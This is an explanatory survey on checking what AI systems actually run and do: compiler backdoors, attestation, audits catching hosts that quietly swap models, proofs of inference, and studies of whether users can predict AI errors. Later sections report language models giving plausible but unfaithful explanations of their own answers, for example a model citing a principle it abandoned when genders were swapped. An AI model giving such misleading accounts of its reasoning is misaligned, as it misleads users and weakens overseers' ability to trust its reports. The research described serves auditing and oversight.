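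The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but compiling either one with the installed compiler produced a compromised program. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack within his organisation. A colleague noticed it because a mistake made the compiler one byte longer every time it compiled itself. In a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked other programs, or even hardware microcode, where tampering is harder to detect.

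Reproducible builds partly solve this problem. Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different files, because the compiler may record details such as the time or the name of a folder. Projects such as Debian, a version of Linux, try to remove these differences so that everyone gets an identical file. If volunteers compile the published code and their file matches the official download, the developer hasn't added anything that isn't in the published code.

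This check would not expose Thompson's attack if all the volunteers used his compiler. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a further check. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. An attacker could pass this check only by compromising both compilers in compatible ways.

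People can check a program this way only if they can download it. When a company runs the program on its own servers, users need evidence of what software those servers are running, which hardware attestation can provide. The server's processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. It computes a hash of the software the server loads and signs the hash with this key. The user's device can then check the signature and compare the hash with the published software's hash.

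Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple keeps a public log of the software versions its servers may run, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server that attests that it is running a version in the log. Researchers can download the software and run it on a Mac with demonstration models to look for code that would store people's requests. They can't use it to measure how often Apple's own models give wrong answers. They also have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple makes the chips as well as the software.

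With other services, users have to trust a separate chip manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Operators also have physical access to their servers, and manufacturers generally don't promise to protect against every attack this makes possible.

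### Testing hosted models

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them. A host can save money by rounding the weights or substituting a smaller model, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) seems to be the first systematic check of whether hosts' outputs match those of the published weights.

An auditor runs the published weights herself to collect reference answers, then sends the same prompts to the host. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical models can answer the same prompt differently, and she has to compare the two sets of answers as a whole. Gao and colleagues did this by pairing answers to the same prompt and counting the positions where both had the same character.

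Suppose two reference answers match at 80 positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host's answer match at only 70. The measured difference is 80 + 80 − 2 × 70 = 20, whereas for a faithful host it would be close to zero. To check whether this could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the two collections, split the pool at random many times and recalculate the difference for each split. If fewer than 1% of the splits give a difference of 20 or more, she concludes that the host is not serving the reference model.

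In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that the researchers had altered by rounding the weights or adding a watermark. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one model, across nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version.

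The test flagged 11 of the 31, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Together AI passed every test, even though it was one of only two hosts that disclosed changes that could affect outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that nobody shared the results with the company before publication.

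A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in output correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The test also can't show whether a difference in output came from rounding, a software bug or something else.

### Newer tests and partial substitution

Small changes to a model are still hard to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods and found that none reliably recognised 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether an auditor can detect a reduction in precision from 16 to 4 bits depends on the model and the prompts.

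A host could also use a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for 10% of requests, and each substituted answer has a 30% chance of revealing the switch, then on average only 3% of all answers would reveal it. An auditor would need to send about 100 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one such answer.

Companies that resell access to closed models pose another problem, because the auditor has no weights to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, using answers from the official services as the reference. It found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the result covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

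Honest hosts also differ from one another because they use different software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model across a range of settings. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. In 13 of 16 experiments, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that substituted another model for 10% of requests. It wrongly flagged any of the 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

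With these error rates, the audit is accurate enough to help choose which hosts to investigate, but not to accuse one of cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints cheat in this way. If the audit catches 69% of them and wrongly flags 6.9% of the rest, it flags about 35 cheating endpoints and 66 honest ones.

### Unannounced updates

An accurate inspection can go out of date. Kroll and colleagues describe the extreme case of a system that learns from each decision it makes, so any disclosed rule is obsolete as soon as it is published. Most chatbots don't work like this, but their operators can change the weights, the system prompt or the serving software at any time. If an operator makes these changes at random times, every four weeks on average, an audit that takes six weeks has a 22% chance of describing the current system when it is published.

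Auditors can at least detect many updates by saving a service's answers on the day of the inspection and later using them as the reference collection in Gao and colleagues' test. In simulations, the test had a better than even chance of detecting extra training on 1,000 examples, even when the model had seen each only once. Training on computer code also changed the answers to prompts taken from Wikipedia, so auditors don't need to guess which topic an update concerns. But the test does not show whether the old error rates still hold, so after a positive result auditors have to measure them again.

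A service can also use more than one model under the same name. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reported that professional testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell which model had answered them. Anthropic's safety classifiers had screened their prompts and sent some to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that missing information about how companies build and deploy models threatens the conclusions researchers draw from them.

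### The cost of proving a model's computation

In principle, the method proposed for the visa lottery would solve this problem. The provider would publish a commitment to its weights and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. If it changed the weights, it would need a new commitment, so customers would notice. But the proofs would be difficult to compute, because a language model performs billions of calculations for every token (a word or word fragment) it writes.

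The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) described them as impractical, citing an estimate from *TOPLOC*, an earlier paper on checking models' computations. By that estimate, one leading system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, plus 23 days to generate commitments. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. It also described FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figure for zkLLM, an older system.

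| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token text, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The times are not directly comparable, because a FlashProve proof by default covers only the token that follows the text, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply. Solberg works for a company that develops such proofs, but he has published the code so that others can repeat his measurements.

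A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is too expensive for every answer, but customers could demand proofs of a random sample. Suppose a provider gives 10,000 answers and secretly uses a cheaper model for 1,000 of them. After receiving all the answers, a customer picks 100 at random and demands proofs, which would cost about $6.40 in total. The chance that the sample includes none of the cheaper model's answers is about 1 in 38,000. As in the lottery, the provider must commit to the weights first and must not be able to predict the selection.

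Sable currently suits only open-weight models, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct secret weights. It also requires the provider to run a special version of the model. Ordinary software rounds numbers in ways that can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once, so Solberg replaced all the arithmetic with exact operations on whole numbers. On a standard text, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The difference may matter less in practice, since the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

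Song argues that a proof about a whole-number version of a model proves nothing about the model that providers actually run. His system checks random samples of the ordinary computation and accepts small rounding differences. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. He has produced complete proofs only for much smaller models. On present evidence, a provider that wants to prove every step of an answer has to serve a whole-number version of its model.

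### Valid proofs of wrong answers

Kroll and colleagues stress that applying an announced rule consistently does not make the rule a good one. Even if the tax helpline could prove that every answer came from the AI system it had disclosed, 42% of the answers about recent changes in the law would still be wrong.

Proofs of inference also take the model's input as given, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return. If xAI had proved that Grok 4 produced the "MechaHitler" answer, the proof would have confirmed that the model ran correctly on the search results, including the meme.

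But proof that the disclosed system is the one in use can make other evidence more useful. If an auditor has measured the helpline system's two error rates and the provider proves that it still runs the same model with the same prompt and tools, an adviser can keep using those rates.

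## Whether users can learn where a system fails

The tax adviser can use the helpline system's two error rates only if she recognises which questions depend on a recent change in the law. For most tasks nobody has published such rates. Users form their own ideas of where a system fails from mistakes they notice or from other people's warnings. Researchers have tested these ideas by showing people a system's successes and failures, or by describing its weak points, and then asking them to predict what it will get wrong next.

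### Simple and consistent boundaries

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define an error boundary as a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. A decision boundary, by contrast, separates inputs that get different answers. A loan program's decision boundary separates the applicants it approves from those it refuses, while its error boundary separates its correct decisions from its incorrect ones, and either group may include both approvals and refusals.

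One study of how people learn an AI's error boundary, meaning which cases it gets wrong, used a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI assistant called Marvin suggests an answer. The player gains 4 cents for accepting a correct suggestion and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The player can also press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. Players could only use the feedback after each round to learn when to distrust Marvin. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts breaks even (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16), while one who knows the error boundary earns 3.2 cents a round on average.

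Marvin was wrong about every small circle, but one player took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour was irrelevant. After an early loss she began to reject small red circles, but she went on accepting small blue ones and lost money on those. She learned to reject the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one.

Players learned simple boundaries more easily. They scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also tended to fall as the number of visible features rose, probably because players had more possible rules to consider. If each feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules like "Marvin fails when the object is both red and square" for objects with three features, and 180 for objects with ten.

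Bansal and colleagues also found that people learn a boundary better when it is consistent, meaning that the system always fails on one side of it and never on the other. Real systems often seem inconsistent to users. A program may use laboratory results that a doctor hasn't seen, so it succeeds with one patient and fails with another who looks the same to her. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable, no matter what information the program has.

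These players had immediate feedback on every answer, whereas a tax adviser may never hear that a caller got a wrong answer. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. That may have removed some who tried and failed, and so made the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update can make a user's experience misleading even if it makes the system more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where she has stopped looking for them.

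They measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 850, the score can be anywhere from 81% to 100%. It is 81% (650 ÷ 800) if all 150 of the new version's errors are on cases the old version got right.

To test the effect of updates in the assembly-line game, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Some players got a compatible update, which removed errors without adding any. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players did better than players with no update. Others got an update that introduced new errors, and they did worse than players with no update because they had to learn where Marvin now failed.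 Their performance later stabilized, so the experiment is good evidence that such an update harms performance at first, but it does not show that the harm would last.

Ordinary retraining can produce incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second versions were better at every task, but their average compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Few product updates involve 25 times as much data, so a typical update might disrupt users less. Developers can reduce the disruption by penalizing the new version during training for errors on cases the old version got right. In simulations, modest improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but larger ones reduced it more.

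When a developer announces only that a new version is more accurate, users can't tell whether the old errors were fixed or replaced by different ones. A compatibility score would be more informative, and a description of the new errors would be better still.

### What people conclude from watching a system

Users also generalize from what they have seen a system do to tasks they have never tried it on. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suggest that this is partly why people rely on language models when they shouldn't. Users see a model write poems and answer intricate questions, and assume that it won't get simple arithmetic wrong. This would be a sensible assumption about a person. Arithmetic may no longer be the best example, but current systems still fail at some tasks that seem easier than ones they do well.

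Even on a single task, people can learn little from feedback. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 60 pictures as related to baseball, and showed them the classifier's answer after each prediction. People who saw only the pictures recognised the baseball ones about 98% of the time, so the hard part was predicting the classifier's mistakes.

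The classifier was right on 14 of every 20 pictures, so assuming that it was always right would have given a baseline score of 14. Participants who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0 on the first 20, 13.4 on the next 20 and 12.8 on the last 20, so they were still below the baseline after 40 rounds of feedback. Others also saw each picture's neighbours, the four pictures that the classifier treated as most similar to it, and they averaged 14.3 on the last 20, only just above the baseline. The test was harder than ordinary use because Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose pictures with misleading neighbours.

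People can also miss a very lopsided pattern. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled. The researchers randomly gave each player one of three versions of a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time.

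| Version of the assistant | Stalls missed, per 40 videos | False alarms, per 40 videos | Players who described its errors correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 12 of 19 |
| Few false alarms | 9 | 1 | 4 of 17 |
| Few missed stalls | 1 | 9 | 5 of 16 |

Players used the assistant on 40 videos with feedback and on another 40 without. At the end, 72% said they did not know what types of errors it made or were unsure whether they did. In each of the two lopsided versions, 90% of mistakes were of one type, but only 9 of the 33 players who answered could say which. Another 21 thought the errors were evenly spread. That was also the most common answer among players with the balanced version, so those who got it right may have been giving a default answer.

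Players could have used a rule to decide when to check the lopsided versions' answers. In the version with few false alarms, "stalled" was right 11 times out of 12, but "flowing" was right only 19 times out of 28. A player who knew this could have accepted every "stalled" and looked again at each "flowing".

The assistant still helped people who didn't understand its errors, raising average accuracy from 66% to 73%. Players rejected about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations from the version with many false alarms, compared with about half from the version that missed many stalls. Inkpen and colleagues attribute the difference to players already being better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. Players could use that skill to spot a wrong recommendation without knowing in advance where the assistant would fail.

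### Failures that don't look human

The conditions under which a system fails can be simple to state but almost impossible to guess. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI helper in a small battle based on the computer game StarCraft II. Players could hand control of some soldiers to the AI. The researchers had built in situations in which the AI would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy, such as whenever there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

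This rule has only two conditions, like "blue and square" in the assembly-line game. But players of that game could see that colour and shape might matter, whereas few people would think to check whether they had an odd number of soldiers. How easily someone can learn a boundary therefore depends on whether she would consider the relevant features.

Players quickly formed wrong theories and were slow to give them up. Some saw a few failures, decided that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it again, although it failed in only about a third of the battles. Others gave it human motives, such as fear of large enemies. A few understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that the players' understanding or results improved significantly until they had worked, with guidance, through explanations of the AI's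 actions. Afterwards, players who understood the bottom-left rule could position their own soldiers to draw enemies out of that corner, which kept the AI from failing.

Some systems may have no boundary that anyone could usefully describe. The same team had earlier trained an AI to play Amidar, a 1980s video game, and it usually finished most of the first level. When they removed some or all of the enemies, its score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions without learning any general rule. Its failures depended on the position, but a full description of them might have been only a list of positions.

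Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable but unpredictable one. This fits the results of the assembly-line game, although neither study compared real products in this way. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a study of human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

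If people learn so little from experience, someone else could study the system's errors and describe the patterns to them. Stringham and colleagues divide this work into four stages:

1. Researchers give a model questions with known answers and separate the ones it gets wrong.
2. Software looks for failure patterns and describes them in words.
3. Users learn guidelines based on the descriptions, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable".
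4. An experiment measures whether the teaching worked.

A pattern is worth learning if it accounts for a large share of the errors and if the model is often wrong when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues measure these separately:

- **Coverage** is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by all the model's wrong answers.
- **Error ratio** is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right answers in it.

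If a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, a group of 60 questions with 24 errors and 36 right answers has a coverage of 24 ÷ 100 = 0.24 and an error ratio of 24 ÷ 36 = 0.67. Both measures are necessary. A vague pattern such as "complex problems" might include 90 of the errors and 500 right answers, which gives it a coverage of 0.9 but an error ratio of only 0.18. A single question that the system always gets wrong has an infinite error ratio, but a user may never ask it.

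A user would have trouble discovering the group of 60 by herself. If she asks 100 questions with the same mix of topics, the system will make about ten errors, but only two or three will come from this group. There is a 23% chance that at most one will come from it. She would also have to find out which answers were wrong.

In their analysis, Stringham and colleagues count a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They stress that the right threshold depends on the application. It also depends on what the user would do without the model. A model with an error ratio of *r* on some group is right 1/(1 + *r*) of the time, so someone who is right a fraction *h* of the time on the same questions should avoid the model if *r* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*. For the tax adviser, who is right 80% of the time, the threshold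 is 0.25. For her colleague, who is right 95% of the time, it is about 0.05.

### Finding the patterns automatically

To check whether such patterns exist, Stringham and colleagues grouped test questions by their existing labels. One source was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions labelled by subject. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had an error ratio above 0.5 in every mathematics subject they examined. Two of the health subjects reached that threshold, and together they contained 36.7% of the errors on health questions.

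They then tested whether software could rediscover these patterns from the model's answers. Another AI model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. In its basic form, this scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the set of questions. A more elaborate method, IntegrAI, which first groups questions by numerical measures of similarity, never scored above 3.25.

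A score of 3 often meant that the description left out something important. For abstract algebra, one description from IntegrAI mentioned "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would hardly help someone decide whether to trust an answer about cyclic groups. The ratings also don't penalise a method for inventing extra patterns. Software that returned the five real patterns and 20 false ones could still get full marks, but a user who followed all 25 would often avoid the model needlessly.

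### Teaching 20 people about GPT-3.5's errors

Stringham and colleagues tested whether people can be taught where an AI does well and where it fails. Their 20 participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses and saw the same questions again.

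After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which researchers usually consider large, and chance is an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.0009). The average conceals big differences between subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy of predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
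| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Participants generally improved on subjects that the descriptions mentioned, and most of the declines seem to come from applying a description too widely. They had learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and they may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They correctly predicted failure on those questions 16 times before the teaching but only three times afterwards. They probably made the opposite mistake with machine learning, applying a warning about quantitative calculations to questions that the model could answer.

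So a true statement about a system can make someone's predictions worse if she misjudges which questions it covers.

The study is some evidence that teaching can help, but it can't show by how much. No control group saw the questions twice without teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from thinking about the same questions for longer. Participants probably didn't just remember the answers, because they received no feedback on the first test. The researchers first tried to recruit crowdworkers but trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. Ordinary users might therefore learn less than these volunteers did.

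The scoring may also exaggerate the benefit. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and participants got credit for recognising this. Their score on these questions rose from 0 to 0.63, but it started at 0 because nobody could have recognised the lack of a match before seeing the descriptions. If the overall score includes these questions, they added about 16 percentage points to it (5/20 × 63). The total gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate background in computer science and 20 points for the others, so these five questions could account for most of it.

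### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

According to Stringham and colleagues, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) developed IntegrAI and used it to teach people when to rely on AI. The teaching helped people classify images more accurately with an image-recognition model, but it did not improve their accuracy on MMLU questions when they had help from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo.

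Stringham and colleagues used the same model and descriptions as the MMLU experiment but measured only whether people could tell when to use the AI. Mozannar and colleagues had counted how many questions people got right with its help. Both results could be correct. In the group of 60 questions, the system gets 36 right. The tax adviser would get 48 right alone, so a warning about the group helps her. Someone who can only guess among four options would get 15 right, so she should accept the system's answers even if she knows that 40% of them are wrong.

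The third premise requires only that people can predict failures, so the newer measure is the better test of it. However, predicting a failure helps users only if they have an alternative to the model. A student who learns that a model is bad at abstract algebra can ask a teacher or look in a textbook, but an experiment won't capture this benefit if participants can choose only between the model's answer and their own.

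Weak descriptions may also help explain the earlier result. IntegrAI was poor at recovering the known patterns, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with much better descriptions.

### Whether the patterns shrink as models improve

Stringham and colleagues have some evidence on this from MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems divided among 49 skills. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five skills, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, had only one such skill, with 11.2% of its errors. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, Opus had four while Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. (They excluded one skill on which accuracy was 0%, so these figures leave out what may have been the most teachable pattern.)

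A user of GPT-4o would have had only one pattern to learn, but 89% of the model's errors would have fallen outside it. Both OpenAI models are several generations old, and a result on school mathematics may not apply to legal or medical questions, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

A fixed threshold also excludes patterns as models improve, even if the errors become more concentrated. If the developer of the system with 100 errors in 1,000 answers reduces them to ten, and four of these are in the same group of 60, the group's coverage rises from 0.24 to 0.40. But its error ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.07, far below the threshold of 0.5. A question in the group was about five times as likely to get a wrong answer as a question outside it, and is now about ten times as likely.

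The pattern is now a better guide to where the errors are, but it is no longer a reason for most people to avoid the system. Only someone who is right more than 93% of the time would do better alone. The rest could use the pattern to decide which answers to check. A user who checks every answer in the group will find one error for every 15 checks, compared with one in 100 if she picks answers at random. But she is unlikely to discover the pattern from her own experience, because the system has a 66% chance of getting all six right if she asks six such questions.

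## Whether explanations help people predict behaviour

A failure pattern covers a group of questions, and someone has to find it first. Explanations of single answers are easier to get, since a user can ask a chatbot why it answered as it did. If the explanation reveals what the answer depended on, the user may be able to predict how the system will answer similar questions, including ones it will get wrong.

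### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Researchers measure simulatability in two ways. In forward simulation, an observer predicts a system's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the system's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the system's output on a changed version of the input.

Suppose the tax helpline's AI system tells a caller that he can claim an allowance because his income is below the limit. The counterfactual is the same caller with an income above the limit. An observer who believes the explanation will predict that the system tells him he can't claim. If the system actually based its answer on his age, it will again say he can, and the observer's prediction will be wrong.

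She might have predicted a refusal without any explanation, so researchers test her both ways and subtract:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also calculate a normalised gain by dividing this by the largest gain possible, which here is 30 points, so the result is 30%. A better observer who goes from 90 to 93 gains only 3 points but has the same normalised gain, because the most she could gain was 10.

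Both figures are net gains. Explanations that correct 20 predictions and make 11 others wrong produce the same gain as explanations that correct 9 and make none wrong, though a user would much prefer the second kind.

### Explanations that only sound right

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that determined the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Language models write fluently, so their explanations are usually plausible whether or not they are faithful.

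In one of Mayne and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though nothing in its first explanation would have made a reader suspicious.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of models' self-explanations depended on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence of whether its explanations are faithful.

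One direct test is to ask a model to edit an input just enough to change its own answer, and then give it the edited version. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. The edits changed the models' answers 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. When the models first had to identify the key evidence for their answer, their explanations became more plausible, in that the edits overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important, but less faithful, in that the edits changed the models' answers less often.

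Simulatability, or how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, is a less direct test of faithfulness. A faithful explanation should help, but an unfaithful one can too, for instance by reminding the observer of a relevant fact.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to isolate what explanations add to people's predictions. They asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict whether one model would classify film reviews as positive or negative, and whether another would put a person's income above $50,000. In each test, the students first predicted without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same cases again. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so a student who assumed the model was always right would score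 only 50%.

The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and found clear gains from two. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a prediction and estimates their weights, added 11 points on the income task. An explanation that showed the most similar example known to the model added 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. But the researchers reported 20 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The margins of error were also wide, mostly 8 to 12 points, so they may have missed some real effects.

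Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. Developers who ask users whether they like an explanation may therefore not learn whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour.

In one case, the model classed a review as positive, and one method explained this with a single word, "bittersweet". In the counterfactual version of the review, the researchers replaced that word and two others, and the model's output became negative. The explanation described a condition under which the output would probably stay positive, but it didn't indicate what would happen without "bittersweet". After reading explanations of any kind, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

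In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings. People could predict a simpler model's output more easily, but they were no better at catching its mistakes.

### Language models that explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that models' explanations of their own answers have become useful. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions about records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. Five language models, some of them among the 18, predicted how each tested model would answer the same question about a counterfactual, which was another real record that differed in at most two features.

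Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. The improvement varied much more between subjects, from 6% of the largest possible gain on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and subject, explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened with 15% of explanations from the smallest model and about 7% of those from leading models, and nothing distinguishes these explanations from the rest.

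On income predictions, explanations misled more often when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this was mostly because the explanations described the models' use of relevant facts poorly, not because they concealed a social bias. Randomness explains only some of the failures. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. For one Qwen model, this limited the normalised gain to 78%, but the actual gain was 36%.

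The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes were about nine-tenths as useful. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining tenth, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For a user, it may matter more that most of the benefit came from reasons another capable model could have supplied without knowing what had happened inside the first one.

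Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved a language model's predictions of Llama 3's next answer by 24 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models by an average of 18 points. Brief justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but the gain shrank to about 2 when another model rewrote such evidence as fluent prose.

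### Small gains for people

All these predictors were language models. In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models. They used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers and seven methods of turning each question into a follow-up.

Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. These gains may be inflated because the models could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of question, where random guessing would score 50%. If the researchers counted refusals as wrong predictions, part of the gain came from guessing more often.

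The 28 human participants improved much less, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On follow-ups that overturned an assumption in the original question, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

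Participants did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read an explanation that mentioned programmes providing free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and reasoned that few pupils were therefore guaranteed lunch. Others relied on a convincing detail that turned out to be irrelevant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

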